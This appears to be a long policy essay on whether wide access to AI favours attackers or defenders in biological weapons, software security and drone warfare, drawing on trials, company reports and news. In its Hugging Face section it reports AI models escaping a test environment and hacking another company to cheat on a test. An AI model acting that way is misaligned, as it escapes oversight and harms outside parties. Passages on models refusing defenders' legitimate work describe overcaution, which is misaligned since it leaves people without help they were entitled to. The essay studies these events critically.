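In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps people who have to do the work by hand. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them the use of a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic,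 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety filters were off.

Together, the tasks resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, though the participants worked with a harmless virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and practised forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

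AI did seem to help a little along the way. 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual techniques better by watching them.

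Nine successes are too few for a firm conclusion. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with AI being anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial help, but they are evidence against mid-2025 AI having made beginners many times more capable.

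A real attacker would face difficulties that the participants did not, because the participants had a working laboratory stocked with the materials they needed and could do the tasks separately instead of as one project. But the participants worked alone and had eight weeks, while Aum had years and could recruit trained scientists. Hong and colleagues also warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because AI was improving and people might connect it to tools that automate laboratory work.

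### Known weapons and new ones

AI has improved a great deal since the trial. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Ortutay (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had described its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, as "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic said the evidence was no longer certain for its current models. Opus 4 was among the models in the trial, so the trial provides little evidence of what today's AI can do, especially for skilled people.

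Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known kinds of weapons, and CB-2 covers new kinds. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report released with the model in September, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic judged that the model's weaknesses still limited its ability to replace scarce human experts.

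Whether a disease is known or new also matters for defense. Doctors may already have a test, a drug or a vaccine for a known disease, and the United States stores enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. Against a new disease, doctors would start where they were with Covid-19 in January 2020, when they had the virus's genome but no vaccine.

Later in the autumn Anthropic tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, by having experts use it on difficult research problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the experts' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of 16 participants who worked on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to misidentify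 minor variations on existing work as new ideas. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached CB-2, but doubted that tests like these would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

More specialized AI can already write the genomes of simple viruses. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used it to design viruses that infect only bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 worked, and the scientists needed laboratory tests to find them. They had kept viruses that infect people out of the AI's training data. Harvard's Belfer Center says the danger comes from the combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing, and considers lower barriers to existing techniques the most immediate risk.

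It can be very hard to tell an attacker from a defender. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. In one, somebody wanted help with a grant application for research on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Ortutay notes that such work could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the research it stopped was legitimate, and blocked it because missing a real weapons project could do so much harm. The influenza dispute raised the same problem, but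 there an advisory board made the decision instead of a company.

Caution of this kind also hinders defenders. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had made its Fable 5 model block about 85% fewer biology requests, because it had been turning away too many harmless ones. The company still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology, which vaccine designers also need. Biomedical researchers can apply for a less restricted model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That arrangement is meant to give defenders better AI than attackers have, whereas the distribution argument relies on giving both the same AI.

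### Defenses that work on any disease

Defenders can stop an epidemic without protecting everybody if they get *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects, below 1. If *R* would otherwise be 3, they need to prevent a little over two-thirds of transmissions, which is far easier than blocking 99.999% of attacks.

Several mediocre measures can together stop an outbreak. Suppose cleaner indoor air prevents 40% of transmissions, masks prevent 40% of the remainder, and isolating the sick prevents 30% of what is left. *R* then falls from 3 to 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.76, and the outbreak dies out. The same measures would reduce an *R* of 6 only to about 1.5, and the disease would keep spreading. Masks and isolation also start only after somebody notices the outbreak. Until then, only the cleaner air reduces transmission, and an *R* of 3 falls only to 1.8.

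Cleaning the air is an old idea. The engineer William Wells had installed ultraviolet lamps in some Philadelphia classrooms before a measles epidemic in 1941. About 13% of the susceptible children in those classrooms caught measles, compared with about 54% in other classrooms. Later trials were disappointing, partly because children also infected each other elsewhere, such as on school buses. Newer lamps use a kind of ultraviolet light that appears to be safer for people. In an experiment published in 2022, they killed about 98% of the airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber within minutes. At an assumed $1,000 a room, fitting ten million crowded rooms would cost $10 billion and take years.

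Respirators protect people immediately if governments have stockpiled them. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted half-face respirator reduces the wearer's exposure by 90%. A reusable one costs around $30, so equipping 50 million essential workers would cost about $1.5 billion. Those workers could keep food, water and hospitals going while other people stayed at home.

Early detection makes every other measure more effective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and looking for fragments that increase almost exponentially, as those of a new epidemic would. An American program that tested arriving air travellers in 2021 and 2022 found two new COVID-19 variants 7 and 43 days before anyone else in the country reported them. If infections double every five days, a 43-day head start means acting when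 27,000 people have caught the disease instead of 10 million. However, the program was looking for variants of a known virus, and an unfamiliar virus is harder to recognize. Routine monitoring is fairly cheap. In 2023 the US government signed a five-year, $38 million contract for wastewater testing, though sequencing everything in the water would cost more.

Defenders can also stop some attacks before there is any disease to detect. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for sequences from dangerous organisms. A trade group whose members do this has estimated that they account for about 80% of the market, but the checks have been largely voluntary.

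In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI could weaken these checks. Working only on computers, they used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins into more than 70,000 variants, many of which the screening software missed. The flaw was much like a zero-day in software, and the researchers told the makers of the screening programs before publishing. By the time the public heard of it, the makers had updated their programs, which then caught on average 97% of the variants most likely to work.

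| Defense | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine for a new disease | Design; planning of trials and production | Trials on people, manufacture, vaccination |
| Cleaner air | Design of lamps and ventilation | Installation, building by building |
| Respirators | Little, beyond better designs | Manufacture and storage before an attack |
| Early detection | Finding an unfamiliar sequence in the data | Collecting samples in enough places |
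| Screening of DNA orders | Recognizing disguised sequences | Getting every supplier to take part |

Preparing for pandemics costs little compared with the damage they can do. The International Monetary Fund expected COVID-19 to cost the world $12.5 trillion in lost output by 2024. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank put the yearly shortfall in funding for pandemic preparedness at about $10.5 billion, or roughly $1.30 per person worldwide. The majority could afford the defense even if an attack cost far less, as with locks and crowbars.

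### If everyone had equally good AI

The well-meaning majority can probably keep pace with attackers who use agents that do not spread from person to person. Such an attack could still kill many people, but it would not grow by itself, and doctors could treat some of the victims while the police looked for the attacker. The small death tolls Alexander cites are most informative about attacks of this kind.

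If someone with the necessary skill released a new contagious disease in 2026, when classrooms have unfiltered air and vaccines take months to arrive, the attacker would probably have the advantage even if every defender had the same AI. Vaccines can already be designed quickly, so better AI would save little time at that step. The main protection at present is that very few people have both the skill and the wish to carry out such an attack. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that, by mid-2025, AI had done little to give beginners that skill. Anthropic's doubts about its newer models concern people who are already skilled, and automated laboratories could eventually make manual skill less important for everyone.

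Suppose that barrier fell and ten million people could make such a disease, each with a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year. The world could then expect ten attempts a year. If defenders could reliably reduce *R* to 0.76 once they had noticed an outbreak, each attempt would cause only a limited outbreak, and its size would depend mainly on how soon they noticed it. Each outbreak would still be a tragedy, but people could learn from it, much as banks learn from fraud. If the same defenses reduced *R* only to 1.5, any of the ten attempts could cause a pandemic.

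In biology, the distribution argument holds only if the defenses are in place before the skill barrier falls. Giving everyone AI might help people design better lamps, respirators and tests, but a household cannot use its AI to clean the air in its children's school. A laboratory can publish an AI in an afternoon, while fitting ten million rooms with lamps takes years, and somebody has to agree to pay for it before an epidemic starts.

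## Cyberattack: would attackers keep the advantage?

Bostrom asked whether cyberwarfare might favour attackers, as his example of a cheap organism does, and many security experts think it already does. But if both sides have equally good AI, it should help defenders more in software than in other fields, because an AI can find a flaw, write a repair and test it without waiting for a factory or a clinical trial. The repair is a file, so defenders have nothing like ten million rooms to fit with lamps. Most of the delay comes afterwards, while people check the repair and install it.

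### One flaw against all of them

The usual argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one flaw, while defenders have to close them all. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in a post that slash-trash-foutoir (2017) reprinted, added that modern networks are very complex and that attackers choose when and how to strike. Smythe, in *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, describes a growing consensus among American military leaders that offense has the advantage, and disputes it. Scholars also seem to lean toward the view that offense has the advantage but have not reached a consensus, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025).

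Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same independent chance *f* of finding any one of them. The chance that attackers find at least one that the defenders miss is

1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *f*))^100.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds 90% of them. The chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw the defenders missed is then 99.99%. If each side finds 99%, the chance is still 63%, and at 99.9% it is about 10%. The shift towards defense that Garfinkel and Dafoe described therefore comes only once defenders find almost every flaw.

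This sum leaves out some of the defenders' advantages. The maker of a program can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every customer, while an attacker has to break into each network separately. The maker can also search the source code for flaws before selling the program, when no attacker has seen it. Open-source software is a partial exception, since attackers can read the code too.

A flaw also only gets an intruder into the network. An intruder who wants a bank's records still has to find them and get them out without setting off an alarm. If that takes ten steps and defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each one, only about 11% of intruders succeed. Inside the network, the usual argument favors the defenders instead, because the intruder has to avoid every alarm and the defenders need only one to work.

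### What Stuxnet cost

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that cyberspace as a whole favours neither attackers nor defenders. She compares what each side stands to gain after subtracting what it spends, and finds that the balance depends on the operation. Stealing data from a badly run company is cheap, for example, but sabotaging machinery is much more expensive.

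Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that disrupted the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. She attributes it to the United States and Israel. She estimates that it probably cost them far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed Iran's nuclear program by less than three months. To do precise damage, the attackers had to know how the plant controlled the pressure in its centrifuges. Engineers often pass on such knowledge in person without writing it down, so the attackers needed spies as well as programmers.

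Nobody outside the governments involved knows the real costs, and by a different method of counting, the defender spent seven dollars for each dollar the attackers spent. Slayton also warns against complacency, because both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at much more than the operation cost, and a determined government may be willing to pay for such an operation.

Slayton also argues that attackers have won mostly because defenders were badly managed. An organization that checks for common errors, keeps scanning and keeps its software up to date does much better than one that doesn't, even though a complex system in principle has too many flaws for anyone to find them all in time. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reached a similar view after spending more than 500,000 hours investigating break-ins during 2025. Kutscher (2026) wrote in *M-Trends 2026* that the vast majority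 of break-ins still came from basic human and systemic failures, and that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

According to Slayton, both the attackers and the defenders in the Stuxnet case spent most of their money on skilled labor. An AI that does skilled work should therefore make both attack and defense cheaper. It would make the biggest difference to those who could not afford experts before, including small hospitals as well as lone criminals.

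### A head start for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that other developers would soon have equally capable models, perhaps without safeguards, and that defenders needed to act first. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, and promised them up to $100 million of free use. In June, Anthropic extended the offer to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

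The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers have since repaired both.

How much of this was new is debatable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, or working out how to use it in an attack. Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at exploiting flaws, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding them. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but the $100 million might explain much of that increase, since earlier models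 might have found the same flaws if anyone had paid for as much searching.

If Epoch AI is right, the clearest advance was in exploiting flaws, which attackers need to do more than defenders, since a defender can repair a flaw without exploiting it. The skill still helps defenders somewhat, because when an AI exploits a flaw it shows that the flaw is real, so people waste less time on false alarms.

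The review includes curl, a widely used data-transfer program that is among the most heavily checked software in the world. Its developers had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer took this as evidence that the model was no better at finding flaws than its predecessors. It may also mean that there was little left to find. If so, flaws in a program of ordinary size can run out, and the argument that defenders will have the advantage in the long run depends on that.

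Other evidence points the other way. Using Mythos Preview, Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Firefox evidently still had undiscovered flaws, despite its many users and professional security team.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI, called the model a step up over its predecessors. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. AISI also ran a simulated attack on an industrial plant, called Cooling Tower. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, Epoch AI notes, while every other model failed all ten. A simulated plant exists entirely on a computer, but the details that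 Stuxnet's makers needed did not, so this result narrows the gap that Slayton described without closing it.

### Finding faster than fixing

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, again as *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain.

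| Serious flaws in open-source projects, April–May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked so far by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Judging by the rate at which checkers were confirming its findings, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and the projects had repaired about 2% of them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in figures like these and complained that Anthropic would not release the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

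Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Many reports were recent, and developers conventionally have 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder publishes it. Some projects repair flaws without announcing it. The volunteers also could not keep up. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were much quicker, fixing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with an ordinary public model. That difference fits Slayton's view that organization matters more than technology.

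The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws. If they repair 5% of the remaining flaws each month, a six-month head start lets them fix about a quarter of them. At 20% a month, they would fix about three-quarters.

Attackers have meanwhile become faster. Mandiant measures the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixes. It was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024 it was −1 day, and the estimate for 2025 is −7 days, which means attacks now begin on average a week before the patch is released. The average covers only flaws that were exploited, and most never are. AI can't be the main cause of the speedup, since nearly all of it happened before Mythos Preview.

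Defenders, by contrast, have become slower. Security Point Break (2026), summarizing the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of breaches, reports that the median time to repair a flaw that attackers were known to be using rose from 32 days to 43. Organizations made 63.7 million repairs in 2025, about 30% more than the year before, but the number of flaws on their machines rose from 296 million to 527 million, so the share they repaired fell from about 17% to 12%.

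A company that always took 43 days to install security patches would have finished 20 days before the average attack in 2018, but 50 days after the average attack in 2025.

Installing repairs faster can also cause failures. In November 2026 Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency and the US Federal Aviation Administration all had breakdowns, and the one at the aviation agency stopped flights for hours. The Associated Press reporters Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, wrote that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security repairs and other malfunctions. The government saw no sign of an attack or of any link between the breakdowns. But organizations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found, which the reporters noted can cause new faults. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive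 (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, thought the absence of an attack made the situation worse.

This is weak evidence that AI caused the breakdowns, but the tradeoff between testing repairs and installing them quickly is real. Suppose an untested repair has a 2% chance of crashing a hospital's computers, and testing it would remove that risk but take 20 days. If attackers have a 0.05% chance of getting in on each of those days, waiting carries a 1% risk of a break-in. Assuming a crash and a break-in are equally bad, the hospital should test first. If AI makes a break-in five times as likely each day, the risk from waiting rises to almost 5%, and the hospital should install the repair at once. Part of the harm from better attackers would then come as accidental crashes, even if every attack failed. Defenders' AI could reduce both risks by testing repairs in hours.

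### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an AI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the AI ran the intrusion from beginning to end and reached some internal data and several of the company's credentials. The AI was inside the company's systems for about two and a half days, according to a timeline Hugging Face published later, and investigators recovered a record of about 17,600 actions.

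Hugging Face's own AI flagged the attack. The company's security staff then tried to use leading commercial models to analyze the record, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. The analysis, which would usually have taken days, took hours.

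On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally caused the attack when its models escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure how well they could attack. One was a more capable model that it had not yet released (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

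This was an accident, not misuse, by the definitions used here, since nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. It is closer to Alexander's Dr. Amoral than to Levy's Dr. Evil. It also happened at a laboratory that was keeping its strongest model private, so secrecy did not prevent it.

The incident is mixed evidence about whether attackers would keep the advantage. The defenders probably had the weaker AI, but they still noticed the intruder, shut it out and closed the way in. They did so only after the models had taken the test answers they were seeking, and a thief who wanted customers' data might also have had enough time. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concluded that only the intruder's speed and independence were new, and that familiar precautions, such as giving each program as little access as possible, still applied.

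Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew a conclusion much like the one Altman drew in 2015. He called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026), and he sees open source as the quickest way to provide it (Forlini, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). Delangue's business depends on open models. Hugging Face was more careful in its own account, saying the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

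In April, Simon Willison, an independent programmer and blogger, supported restricted access in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), accepting that the software industry needed time to prepare. By July he feared that limits meant to make people safer might be making them less safe. He could reasonably hold both views, because the limits help while defenders are using the time to prepare but hurt any defender left without the better tools. In October Anthropic widened a program that gives approved security professionals its strongest models with fewer restrictions. That access might have been enough for Hugging Face if it had applied before the weekend of the attack.

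### Proof instead of search

Defenders can never be sure that a search has found a program's last flaw, but they can prove that the program has no flaws of a given kind. A test runs a program on one input at a time, while a mathematical proof can cover every possible input at once. Even an eight-byte input has about 18 billion billion possible values, which would take a computer nearly 600,000 years to test at a million a second.

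Experts have done this for decades, but it takes a lot of labour. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its AI, working with a company called Theorem, had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are pieces of code that other programs reuse. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. No person could read that much. But as Kleppmann (2025) had pointed out in *Prediction*, a small program can check a proof mechanically and reject it if any step is wrong, so it does not matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense.

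The distribution argument requires the defenders' AIs to do what the defenders want. Mechanical checking also makes this less of a concern, because an AI that had gone wrong would have great difficulty getting a bad proof past the checker, though somebody would still have to choose the right thing to prove.

Defenders can prove that a certain kind of attack on a program is impossible, which gives them an advantage that attackers cannot match. AI can only find flaws that exist, so even a much better AI wouldn't help an attacker carry out an attack that has been proved impossible. Galois, which sells this kind of work, suggests in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that proofs could replace the race to repair flaws.

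The proofs so far cover much less than that. They show that 239 entry points to the libraries cannot cause a crash or a memory error, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes on a simplified model of one kind of computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A program without such errors can still show one customer another customer's bank balance if its designers forgot to forbid it. Programmers also keep writing new code, so they would have to prove each new version.

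Some attacks don't need a flaw in the code. Among the break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2025, attackers got in through software flaws in 32% of cases and by persuading someone over the phone in 11%. Fixing every software flaw would not stop those calls, and AI can make them. Banks and employers can make a stolen password useless on its own, for instance by also requiring a physical key, but they have to buy the keys and persuade people to carry them.

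### Machines that nobody updates

A phone that updates itself every month can benefit from all this, but a twenty-year-old controller in a waterworks may not, because its maker may have gone out of business or the waterworks may have to shut down to install an update. If a million such machines are in use and their owners replace 100,000 a year, half a million will still be running after five years, with every flaw that AI has found in the meantime.

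The devices that connect an organization's network to the internet, such as routers, are already a weak point. Organizations fully repaired barely half of the flaws that attackers exploited in these devices in one year, and the repairs took a median of 32 days, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*. Kutscher adds that the devices usually cannot run ordinary security software. In some cases intruders stayed hidden in them for nearly 400 days, while many organizations keep their records for only 90 days, so the evidence of how the intruders got in was gone by the time anyone noticed them.

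The same AI helps attackers more than defenders when the target is an old device. It makes old flaws easy to find, but the device's owner usually can't change its software, even if an AI has written a perfect fix. Owners who could prevent an attack may not care, since the harm can fall on other people. In 2016 criminals took over hundreds of thousands of home cameras and routers and used them to knock major websites offline, and most of the devices' owners never noticed.

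Owners can protect some old machines without repairing them, by disconnecting them from the internet or putting a newer device in front to filter what reaches them. Slayton's argument is also somewhat reassuring, because an attacker who gets into a waterworks still has to learn how it runs before doing precise damage. But switching something off takes less knowledge than sabotaging it quietly, and patients can die while a hospital's computers are down. If attackers and defenders have equal AI, any lasting advantage for attackers in software is probably over old machines like these.

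### Altman's argument with computers in place of bombs

May asked why more good people with nuclear bombs would make anyone safer. In software, wide access to AI does help defenders, because they can use it to find and fix flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit. The distribution argument is therefore much stronger for cyberattacks than for engineered diseases.

But it works for a different reason from the one Altman gave. He relied on good people outnumbering bad ones, but most good people cannot repair the software they use. A fairly small number of companies and volunteers make the repairs, so more helpers make software safer only if they also help with that work. Giving AI to a billion more people would mean many more attackers and many more reports of flaws, and the volunteers were already struggling to handle large numbers of worthless reports written by AI.

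Supporters of openness sometimes borrow a different argument from open-source software, that many people reading the code will find its faults. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, objects that this mostly does not apply to open weights. Nobody can find a fault in a model by reading its billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code. The model helps defenders because they can use it on their own software, whether or not they can inspect the model.

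The transition may still be costly. Anthropic put the cost of cybercrime at around $500 billion a year, while calling it hard to estimate. That is less than half of 1% of the world's output. Even if the cost tripled for several years, most victims would recover, as they do from bank fraud. But Kutscher warns that extortionists now destroy the backups victims would use to recover. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander expected criminals with open models to do billions of dollars of damage, after which governments would panic and ban such models. He said defenders with the same AI might prevent this, but that he would be shocked if they did.

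Alexander may be right about the next few years even if defenders win in the end, because attackers can use a new model the day it comes out, while many defenders will take months to install security fixes. Open models trail the best closed ones by some months. Project Glasswing was an attempt to use such a gap by giving some 200 organizations powerful AI before the public had it.

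## Drones and nanotechnology: two further cases from Bostrom's list

Bostrom's list of fields where offense might win also includes advanced drones and molecular nanotechnology. Armies have since fought two wars with cheap attack drones, so there is plenty of evidence about what it costs to send one and to stop one. Nobody has built the nanotechnology Bostrom meant, and the main arguments about it are more than twenty years old.

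### The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons

In July 2015, five months before he helped found OpenAI, Musk signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that attack without meaningful human control. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell also signed it, according to *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge University research centre. The letter's example was a small, armed four-rotor drone that hunts for people who fit a description.

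The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no scarce materials, so once major powers mass-produced them, terrorists and warlords would eventually get them. Alexander's bomb made from car parts was frightening for the same reason. A week after the letter, Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2015) also called for an international ban.

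Musk's answer to cheap autonomous weapons in July was that nobody should build them, but his answer to the misuse of AI in December was to give AI to as many people as possible. These views are consistent if people can separate the weapons from the research behind them. Bostrom hadn't heard anyone call for open-sourcing the code of autonomous weapons, but he pointed out that basic AI research is seldom tied to one use. For example, software that detects pedestrians so that a car can brake could also help a drone find people.

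The signatories did not discuss whether anyone could defend against such weapons.

### A $35,000 drone and a $3 million missile

The best-known cheap attack drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that can fly about 2,000 kilometres and explodes on its target. Russia builds its own version, the Geran. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes a price of $35,000, though other estimates run from $20,000 to $80,000. A Patriot missile, one of the best American defenses against aircraft and missiles, costs more than $3 million, about 85 times the study's figure.

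The United States and its allies faced that difference in their 2026 war with Iran. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that Iran fired nearly 2,000 drones and more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first week. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that defenders used over 800 Patriots in three days. At $3.9 million each, the price Small Wars Journal (2026) gives for the newest type, 800 Patriots would cost more than $3 billion. According to Just Security, the manufacturer had made only about 600 of the most advanced Patriots in the previous year, so defenders used roughly sixteen months of production in three days. Some of those Patriots were presumably fired at ballistic missiles rather than drones.

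Comparing the price of a drone with the price of the missile that intercepts it can mislead, because the defender also has to consider the value of what the drone would have destroyed. ORF Middle East's *Rewriting the Missile Math* describes a radar worth over $1 billion that was reportedly disabled by drones costing about $30,000 each. Firing a $4 million missile to save that radar would have been worth the cost. The defender has a problem when the missiles run out, or when the drone is heading for something worth far less than the missile, such as a $50,000 warehouse.

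The attacker also pays for the drones that fail. About 90% of the Shaheds that Russia launched between September 2022 and December 2024 never reached their targets, so CSIS estimated that Russia paid about $350,000 for each target it struck. Striking a target with its most economical missile cost about three times as much. The true figure for the drones may be lower, because many of those that failed were probably cheap decoys.

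### Guns, jamming and drones that hunt drones

Ukraine could not afford to fire Patriots at Shahed drones every night, so it mostly relied on other defenses. Networks of microphones detected the drones by the sound of their engines, and crews shot at them with heavy machine guns and broadcast false satellite signals to send them off course. FPRI's *Better Late Than Never* (2026) noted that by March 2026 such electronic defenses were becoming less effective. Better AI would probably weaken them further, since a drone that navigates by camera needs neither a radio link nor a satellite signal.

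Ukraine then turned to interceptor drones, which chase an attacking drone and ram it or explode beside it. They cost $3,000 to $5,000 each, according to C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026), and by early 2026 they accounted for a third of the Russian aerial targets Ukraine destroyed. Zelensky put their success rate at over 60%, or $8,300 or less per drone destroyed. In February they flew about 6,300 missions and destroyed just over 1,500 drones, a much lower rate. But even if every mission used up a $5,000 interceptor, each success would have cost about $21,000, still less than a Shahed.

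Those sums leave out the radars and crews. Ukraine's defense minister said in 2025 that building a thousand airframes was not the hard part and that the supporting system would take time (DroneXL, 2025). An interceptor commander called Phoenix told C4ISRNET that his pilots mostly flew by hand because the AI features sometimes didn't work, and that he needed better radar. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) describes other interceptors that steer themselves for the last part of the flight, so the operator only has to launch them in the right direction. AI can therefore replace some of the pilots' skill, but it doesn't remove the need to build radars.

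The defenders' advantage did not last. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) tracked launches and interceptions through the year. Interceptors had the advantage by late spring, and Russian attacks declined. Russia then brought in jet-powered drones, about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. These fly at 300 to 350 kilometres an hour, roughly twice as fast as the old ones. A typical interceptor flies at about the same speed, so it cannot catch one from behind. Meduza called the new drones nearly impervious to Ukraine's existing defenses, but added that they cost several times as much as the older model.

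*Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reported that Ukraine was shooting down 55% of Russia's jet drones in September. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) put the rate at 77% in the last week of November, compared with 91% for other drones. The figures come from Ukraine's armed forces, which have an interest in good news. If they are roughly right, the share of jet drones getting past the defenders fell by half in about two months. Stopping one cost between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon, according to *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026).

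Neither attackers nor defenders have kept the cost advantage for long. Anyone who compared the price of a drone with that of a Patriot missile would have concluded that attackers had an overwhelming advantage, but a year later defenders had interceptors that cost a seventh as much as the drones they targeted.

### Damage that grows drone by drone

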